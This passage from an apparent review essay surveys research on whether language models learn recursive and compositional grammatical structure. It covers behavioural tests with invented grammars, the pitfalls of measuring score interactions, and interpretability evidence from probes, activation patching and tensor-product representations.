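A later study gives a more favourable picture of what models can do with written rules. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, gave models a grammar for two invented languages at once. Each rule has a version for each language, as in this fragment for English and Japanese:

```
S  → ⟨ NP VP,  NP VP ⟩
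VP → ⟨ VB NP,  NP VB ⟩
NP → ⟨ I,  watashi wa ⟩
NP → ⟨ the box,  hako wo ⟩
VB → ⟨ open,  akemasu ⟩
```

Applying the first version of each rule gives "I open the box", and applying the second gives "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". The second rule moves the verb to the end. The experiment used invented words, grammars of 25 to 10,000 rules, and sentences of 3 to 50 words that could contain nested clauses. A translation had to match the correct one exactly.

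On the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were almost perfect, a result that guessing could produce in a yes-or-no test but not in this one. Accuracy dropped sharply as the grammar grew and somewhat less sharply as sentences got longer. Changing the word order of the target language made almost no difference, even when the object came first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of human languages. GPT-5's most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target language, leaving a word untranslated and omitting words.

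This pattern suggests that looking up words in a long grammar causes more trouble than rearranging phrases. Models also translated best into Latin script, less well into Cyrillic and worse still into Hebrew. Adding vowel marks to the Hebrew reduced exact matches to 0% for every grammar size and sentence length, although the rules kept the same structure. A score of zero can therefore come entirely from difficulty writing the answer.

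The translation task is easier than RELIC in that its grammars use familiar linguistic categories, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, and arrange them much as human languages do. Someone who knows English could guess most of a sentence's structure without searching through the rules. GPT-5 is also newer than any model in RELIC's results, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the grammars.

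### When the prompt gives only examples

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tests the opposite case, in which the prompt shows examples but not the rules. It uses languages that a finite automaton with three states and three symbols can recognise. These are regular languages, so they don't test unlimited nesting. There are 78,786 such automata, few enough for a computer to try them all.

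In the labelling task, a 0 or 1 after each symbol shows whether the string so far belongs to the language. If the language consists of strings with an even number of a's, "a b a" has the labels 0, 0 and 1. The model sees 30 symbols and has to supply the last label. In the completion task, it sees 30 strings from the language and has to finish a new one.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with a program that tries every automaton and with n-gram programs, which look up what followed the last few symbols when they occurred before. The 6-gram program uses the last five symbols. These are the scores for GPT-5, tested on 30 languages:

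| Method | Labelling | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every automaton | 96.4% | 100% |
| 6-gram program | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5, no explanation | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, told there is a three-state automaton | 96.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5, told a story about rooms and portals | 96.6% | 87.5% |

Without an explanation, all the language models did worse than even a 4-gram program on both tasks. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models have learned particular languages but not a general theory of language. The GPT-5 results on labelling don't fit that conclusion well. When the prompt described the kind of rule to look for, but not the rule itself, GPT-5 did as well as an exhaustive search. At least for this task, its main problem had been identifying the kind of rule to look for.

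The same hint about automata didn't help GPT-5 on the completion task. The story, which represents each state as a room and each symbol as a portal to another room, raised GPT-5's score, but not to the level of the n-gram program. Completion is harder because the examples show only that whole strings belong to the language, not what happens after each symbol. Most models without built-in reasoning gained little from the hints on either task.

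### What a checker can add

A model that often fails may still produce a correct answer given repeated attempts. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* had DeepSeek V3.1 answer each of its formal-language problems 32 times. The model got 12.5% right on a single attempt and 17.4% when its most common answer was used, but at least one of the 32 answers was correct for 39.1% of problems. The gap between 17.4% and 39.1% is the benefit of a perfect checker, which can pick out correct answers that the model can't reliably identify. Accuracy with a perfect checker rose by about five percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled, with no sign of levelling off, though the paper estimates that passing 90% would take more than 10,000 attempts per problem.

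Mathematical proofs in Lean show what AI can do when such a checker is available. Lean is a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked Lean proofs of new results in mathematics and computer science. Such proofs nest arguments inside other arguments and define new names that later steps must use consistently. They are therefore strong evidence that current AI systems can produce long, nested formal text with new vocabulary, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that neural networks can't handle recursive structure at all. They are weaker evidence about applying an unfamiliar grammar, because Lean's own rules stay the same across proofs and a model can learn them in training. A checked proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed first. Lean's error messages can show where an attempt went wrong, so a system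 can repair one step without starting again, whereas the models in RELIC had one attempt and no feedback.

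## Telling missing structure from difficulty: matched tests and evidence from inside the network

RELIC's hardest problems combined a large grammar with a long string, so a low score could come from either. Similarly, a model that fails on a deeply nested string of new words may be struggling with the depth or the words. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by varying words and depth separately and by changing how much help the model gets. They can also examine the network's internal activity, which sometimes shows whether the model has the structure the task needs.

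### Four kinds of string

The strings "dax zup wug fep" and "dax wug fep zup" are a good starting point, because they differ in depth but pair the same nouns and verbs. If the task is to list each noun with its verb, the correct answer is also the same, so a gap in accuracy can't come from the length of the input or the answer. Replacing the words gives four conditions:

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
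| Familiar words | dax zup wug fep | dax wug fep zup |
| New words | blick mub glorp tove | blick glorp tove mub |

A real experiment would use longer strings, perhaps with six clauses side by side or six nested clauses. For each new word, the model would get only a rule or an example that determines its category. The strings should also have the same number of tokens, because a nonce word may be split into three tokens while a familiar word is only one.

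Length needs this much care because a model can handle longer sequences but not deeper nesting. The model in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) stayed 100% accurate on sequences more than 80 times longer than any in training, but failed on purely nested expressions of depth 2 or more, which were rare in its training data. When expressions of depth 2 to 4 made up about 30% of the data, the same architecture generalised to depth 10 but generalised less well to longer sequences.

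The experimenter should then repeat all four conditions with different numbers of examples, and with and without letting the model write out steps. The examples should be shallow, so that they clarify the task without demonstrating the nesting. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) reports that more demanding evaluation methods lowered scores on four kinds of task, including grammaticality judgments. The effect was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data, so a demanding test can exaggerate the difference in underlying ability between large and small models.

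People should take the test with the same instructions, examples and feedback, since Lampinen's matched comparison showed how much differences in preparation can matter. They also have to be tested at every depth. Madhusudan and colleagues found that people scored 83%, 67% and 39% on sentences with one, two and three nested clauses, but 72% on plausible sentences with four. Extrapolating from the first three scores would have predicted a much lower fourth.

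### What each explanation predicts

| | The model lacks structure | The test is difficult or unequal | Structure depends on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep strings, familiar words | Collapse just beyond the depths in training | Gradual decline | Collapse if training never required a general rule |
| Deep strings, new words | Extra loss, because patterns are tied to known words | No more loss than the two difficulties produce together | Extra loss if words kept fixed roles in training |
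| Shallow examples, room for steps | Little gain | Large gain | Little gain on structures that training left out |
| More varied training | Gain only on strings like the added ones | Modest gain from practice | Gain well beyond the added strings |
| People on the same test | Success where the model fails | Trouble in the same places | Success where they have had relevant practice |

These predictions are sharper than any that defenders of the three views have committed to, and a model could easily fit one column of the table on words and another on depth. The four conditions also can't distinguish the view that networks lack structure from the view that training is to blame, because people on both sides expect much the same results from a model already trained on narrow data. To tell those two views apart, an experimenter has to train the same network again on different data.

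### When a larger drop is not a larger difficulty

Suppose a model gets these scores:

| | Shallow | Deep | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| New words | 85% | 40% | 45 points |

Depth seems to do almost twice as much damage when the words are new, which would suggest that the model's grasp of nesting is tied to particular words. But percentages can't go above 100 or below 0, so equal changes in difficulty may produce unequal changes in score. A common alternative is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of correct answers per error:

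```
familiar:  ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.70/0.30)  =  2.944 − 0.847  =  2.10
new:       ln(0.85/0.15) − ln(0.40/0.60)  =  1.735 + 0.405  =  2.14
```

Greater depth divides the odds of a correct answer by a little over eight in both rows, so new words do not make the added depth any harder to handle.

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the driver starts at 40 km/h, but only about 14 if the driver starts at 60. Researchers who study memory or grammar are in a worse position than the driver, because they can't observe the ability they want to measure and usually don't know how it translates into scores. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes the same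 point about yes-or-no judgments, where the effects of two factors can add up on an unbounded scale and still appear to interact on the probability scale.

Log-odds are not automatically the right scale either. Each scale amounts to an assumption about how difficulties combine, and each assumption predicts a different score for deep strings of new words from the other three scores:

| Assumption | Predicted score |
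|---|---|
| Depth costs a fixed number of points | 60% |
| Words and depth are separate hurdles, and the model must clear both | 63% |
| Depth divides the odds by a fixed factor | 41% |
| Depth adds steps, and new words make every step riskier | 32% |

The prediction for separate hurdles is 0.85 × 0.70/0.95. The last row uses the pⁿ model of accumulating slips, in which a fall from 95% to 70% implies about seven times as many steps, and 0.85⁷ is about 0.32. The actual score of 40% is much lower than the separate-hurdles prediction, close to the log-odds prediction, and higher than the pⁿ prediction. Whether the same four scores show that new words make nesting harder therefore depends on which model is used.

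The test also needs many strings. With 200 independent strings in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the two drops in log-odds would be about 0.43, ten times the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 3,800 strings per condition. The calculation suits only tasks in which guessing rarely succeeds. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 40% would be below chance, and scores near 50% would be a poor measure of difficulty on any scale.

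Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, point out that the smallest effect in a two-by-two design can disappear when the scores are rescaled, even if their order is preserved. In the example, depth lowers scores by 35 points on average and new words lower them by 20. The interaction, measured comparably as half the difference between the depth drops for familiar and new words, is only 10 points. They recommend choosing conditions so that the interaction is not the smallest effect.

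One way to get a firmer answer is to match the shallow scores. The experimenter could give the model more information about the new words until it does as well with them as with familiar words on shallow strings, at a level safely below 100%. If the deep scores still differ, no rescaling can remove the interaction, because equal scores stay equal on any scale. (Exact equality is impossible to confirm with noisy data, but a close match leaves little room for dispute.)

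A reversal also survives rescaling, as Wagenmakers and colleagues explain. Madhusudan and colleagues found a reversal in people, who did better on plausible sentences at levels 2 and 4 but better on implausible ones at level 3. If that isn't noise, the effect of plausibility depended on depth on any scale.

### Information that a network may not use

Even a perfect behavioural test leaves some doubt, and Willkomm and colleagues reserve their highest level of evidence for findings about the network's internal workings. The most common way to study these is to train a probe to recover information from the network's activity, such as which word depends on which. If the probe works on new sentences, the activity contains that information in some form.

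A probe may recover a sentence's structure from a network's internal states even if the network makes no use of that structure. A network that keeps track of recent words holds much of the information needed to work out the structure, even if no later layer does so. A powerful enough probe might compute some of the structure itself from that information.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with higher probe scores also distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more accurately. They trained three kinds of probe to recover sentence structure from 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. Across the models, no probe's scores significantly predicted accuracy on the full set of pairs.

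Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" with what they refer to showed a significant relationship. That result may be spurious, because a control probe trained to recover similarities between words rather than syntax could also predict performance on a grammatical test. The researchers also checked individual sentences in some of the harder tests, where they could identify the link that mattered, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Whether the probe found that link matched whether the model chose the right sentence only 40–60% of the time.

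This is good evidence that a high probe score can't replace a behavioural test. It doesn't show that the models ignore syntax, because the probes may have recovered the structure in a different form from the one the models use. For at least one kind of probe, the models' grammar scores also varied too little to show much of a relationship with the probe scores.

A failed probe does not show that structure is missing, either. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes did worse on links between distant words and on deeply nested ones, while unexpected words made hardly any difference. The cause could equally be the model or a probe that handles depth badly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that comparing sentence probabilities usually detects grammatical contrasts better than probing does, but for some contrasts probing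 is better in nearly all models. So either method alone can underestimate what a model has learned.

### Changing a variable inside the network

Researchers get stronger evidence when they change a network's internal activity and see how its output changes. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their task is close to Marcus's infant experiment. Each prompt contains two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern, made of random English tokens, and the model has to complete a third, which it did with 95% accuracy.

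They found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in early layers compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B should come next. Heads in later layers find the token that the predicted letter stands for in the unfinished example.

To check that the marks stand for roles and not words, the researchers used pairs of prompts like "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". Both end in "cup", but that word is the A of an ABA pattern in the first and the B of an ABB pattern in the second. Copying the activity at that position from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer for the other pattern, which would not happen if the activity represented only the word. Disabling the most important heads also quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero,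 while disabling the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all were disabled.

The model uses this structure, which is the kind of variable that Marcus thought the networks of the 1990s could not learn. It isn't perfectly abstract, because the heads' output also carries some information about the particular token. The task has no nesting. The researchers copied activity only for prompts that the model had answered correctly, so their results explain how it succeeds but not what goes wrong when a model fails.

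Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked when such variables develop. They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on the same patterns. To test for a variable, they replaced the average activity for one role with the average for the other and counted how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer. They took this "flip rate" when each model first reached 95% accuracy on problems of the kind it had trained on:

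| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 2 patterns | 0% |
| 100 tokens, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more tokens, 2 patterns | Close to 100% |

Models with similar accuracy were therefore solving the task in very different ways. Li and Webb also trained models on data in which some or all tokens appeared in only one role, then tested them with the roles swapped. This is like testing "hedgehog" as an object after using it only as a subject. A model trained with 100 tokens, all restricted to one role, did well on familiar problems but failed after the swap. Models with a larger vocabulary passed the swap test at every level of restriction.

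This is some of the best evidence that structure depends on training, since the architecture was the same throughout. Even a network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% when its training vocabulary was large. The test symbols came from the training vocabulary, so this result doesn't contradict the proof that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols. A low flip rate may also be temporary. When Li and Webb kept training the models with small vocabularies long after they had mastered the task, the flip rate rose sharply. But these models developed only the first part of the mechanism in Llama, and applied the rule in a different way.

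### Does "jump twice" come from "jump" and "twice"?

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to measure compositional structure with a single number. In mathematics, a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves an operation, so that combining two things and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping them first and then combining. If a network represents phrases this way, its vector for "jump twice" should be predictable from its vectors for the parts. An and Du train a small function to make the prediction and call its average error the homomorphism error:

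```
error  =  average distance between  Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂)  and  Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)
```

Here Φ gives the network's vector for an expression, ∘ combines two expressions, and ⋆ is the trained function that combines their vectors.

Researchers trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN, inserting up to 15 meaningless words such as "foo" into the training commands, and tested them on longer commands without such words. As the number of meaningless words rose, accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the error for phrases like "jump twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to these results accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Adding a penalty for high error during training improved accuracy (p = 0.023).

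The 73% is limited evidence because accuracy varied by only about five points and the added words could have affected both measures independently. The penalty experiment is better evidence because it changed the error directly.

The definition of the error is a more serious problem. In the training method, the vector for "jump twice" is the average of the network's vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the function that predicts it receives both of those vectors as input. A function that took their average would have zero error in any network, whether or not the network processed the phrase correctly. The penalty may have helped by making the vectors more regular in some other way. A more convincing version would predict a vector that the network itself uses for the whole phrase.

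### Words and roles in the same vector

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from a more explicit proposal about how a vector could hold structure. Each word is a filler, each position is a role, and both have vectors. Multiplying every number in a word's filler vector by every number in its role vector gives a table for that word, and the sum of these tables represents the sentence.

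For example, let "dax" be (1, 2) and "wug" be (3, 1), and let the outer clause be (1, 0) and the inner clause (0, 1):

```
dax outer, wug inner:   1 3        wug outer, dax inner:   3 1
                        2 1                                1 2
```

Adding only the word vectors would give (4, 3) both times and lose the difference. Real networks are less tidy, so McCoy and colleagues allow for stretching, rotating and shifting the result. They choose a set of roles, fit the filler and role vectors to imitate a network's activity, and then replace that activity with the imitation. If the network still answers correctly, the imitation has captured the information needed to do so.

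The method worked on small networks of several designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. In seven large language models, it imitated the activity at the full stop after a sentence well enough for another network to reconstruct the sentence. McCoy and colleagues recognised that this showed only what another network could recover. So in GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, they imitated the activity for the variable part of the input at every layer and let the model itself produce the answer. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

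They also edited single parts of the structure. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they removed "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90% of the time. In two of the grammar tasks, edits worked well when they respected sentence structure but not when they respected only word order.

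This is much stronger evidence than a probe's success, because the model's own answers depended on the structure. But it doesn't show that GPT-OSS has a recursive rule. The researchers chose the roles for each task, some sentences had relative clauses but none tested how far nesting could extend, and the model was already good at most of the tasks. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks implement symbols approximately, which is consistent with the failed edits.

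In a further test, McCoy and colleagues fitted the vectors without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third position, and could still imitate the network's activity for those pairs in nearly every case. The network itself had trained on these pairs, so the result shows that its representations are systematic for familiar combinations, but does not show that it can handle new ones.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form compositional representations only for combinations it has met. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word. Its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to its vector for "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in training, the sum would still give a suitable vector for "queen", but the stored vector would not be close to it. Similarly, a network could represent subjects and objects systematically and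 still fail the first time "hedgehog" is an object.

They offer this as a possibility and haven't tested it on a network that fails, though their method would allow it. A researcher could fit vectors to the sentences that a COGS network handles correctly, use them to construct the missing combination of "hedgehog" and object, and insert it into the network. If the network then parsed the sentence, it could already use the combination and had only failed to build it. If it still failed, and the same procedure worked for familiar nouns, the problem would be in the later steps that turn the combination into an answer.
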